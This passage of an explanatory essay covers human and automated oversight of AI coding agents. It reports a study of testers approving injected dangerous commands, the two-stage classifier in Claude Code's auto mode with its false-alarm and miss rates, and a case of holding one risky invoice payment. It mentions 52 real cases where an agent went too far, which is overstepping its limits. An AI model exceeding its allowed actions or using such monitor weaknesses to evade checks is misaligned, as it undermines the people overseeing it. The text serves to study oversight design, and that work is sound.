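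Most commands deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

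An automatic check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session. Testers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding the testers would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also wants customers to use the automatic check, which lets its agents work for longer without interruption. Still, the gap is very large, and users' settings support the same conclusion. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and almost all of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

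The study doesn't show why the testers got worse. They may have become less able to spot a dangerous command or less willing to interrupt their work over one. Research on people who watch for rare signals has found both effects. Clearer warnings might help with the first, but asking the testers less often would probably help with either.

### Making interventions cheaper

A cheaper intervention is worthwhile at a lower chance of error. If the insurer's clerk could hold a doubtful payment at a cost of €5, with the same effect as a €50 override, the threshold would fall from 0.56 to 0.056 percent.

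Claude Code's auto mode checks only the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review and reverse the edits. A second AI model, the classifier, examines riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide what happens next.

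The classifier works in two stages, and the first blocks actions more readily than the second. The first stage is quick, but in a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged, and reduced this to 0.4 percent. However, it also let more dangerous actions through. In a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

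A human overseer can also hold one risky action while the rest of the work continues. Suppose the agent that pays 40 invoices finds that one supplier has changed its bank details, a common sign of fraud. Stopping the agent would delay all 40 payments. The program could instead hold that one payment, prompt the bookkeeper to phone the supplier, and let the agent pay the other 39. The bookkeeper is more likely to read a single request with an obvious reason than the last of 40 identical requests.

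This works only if the program can identify which other steps depend on the held one. It must also hold the email telling the supplier that the money is on its way, keep the invoice marked as unpaid, and block other ways of paying it, such as the company credit card. If all 40 payments came from an account that might run short, letting the other 39 go first could leave too little for the one on hold.
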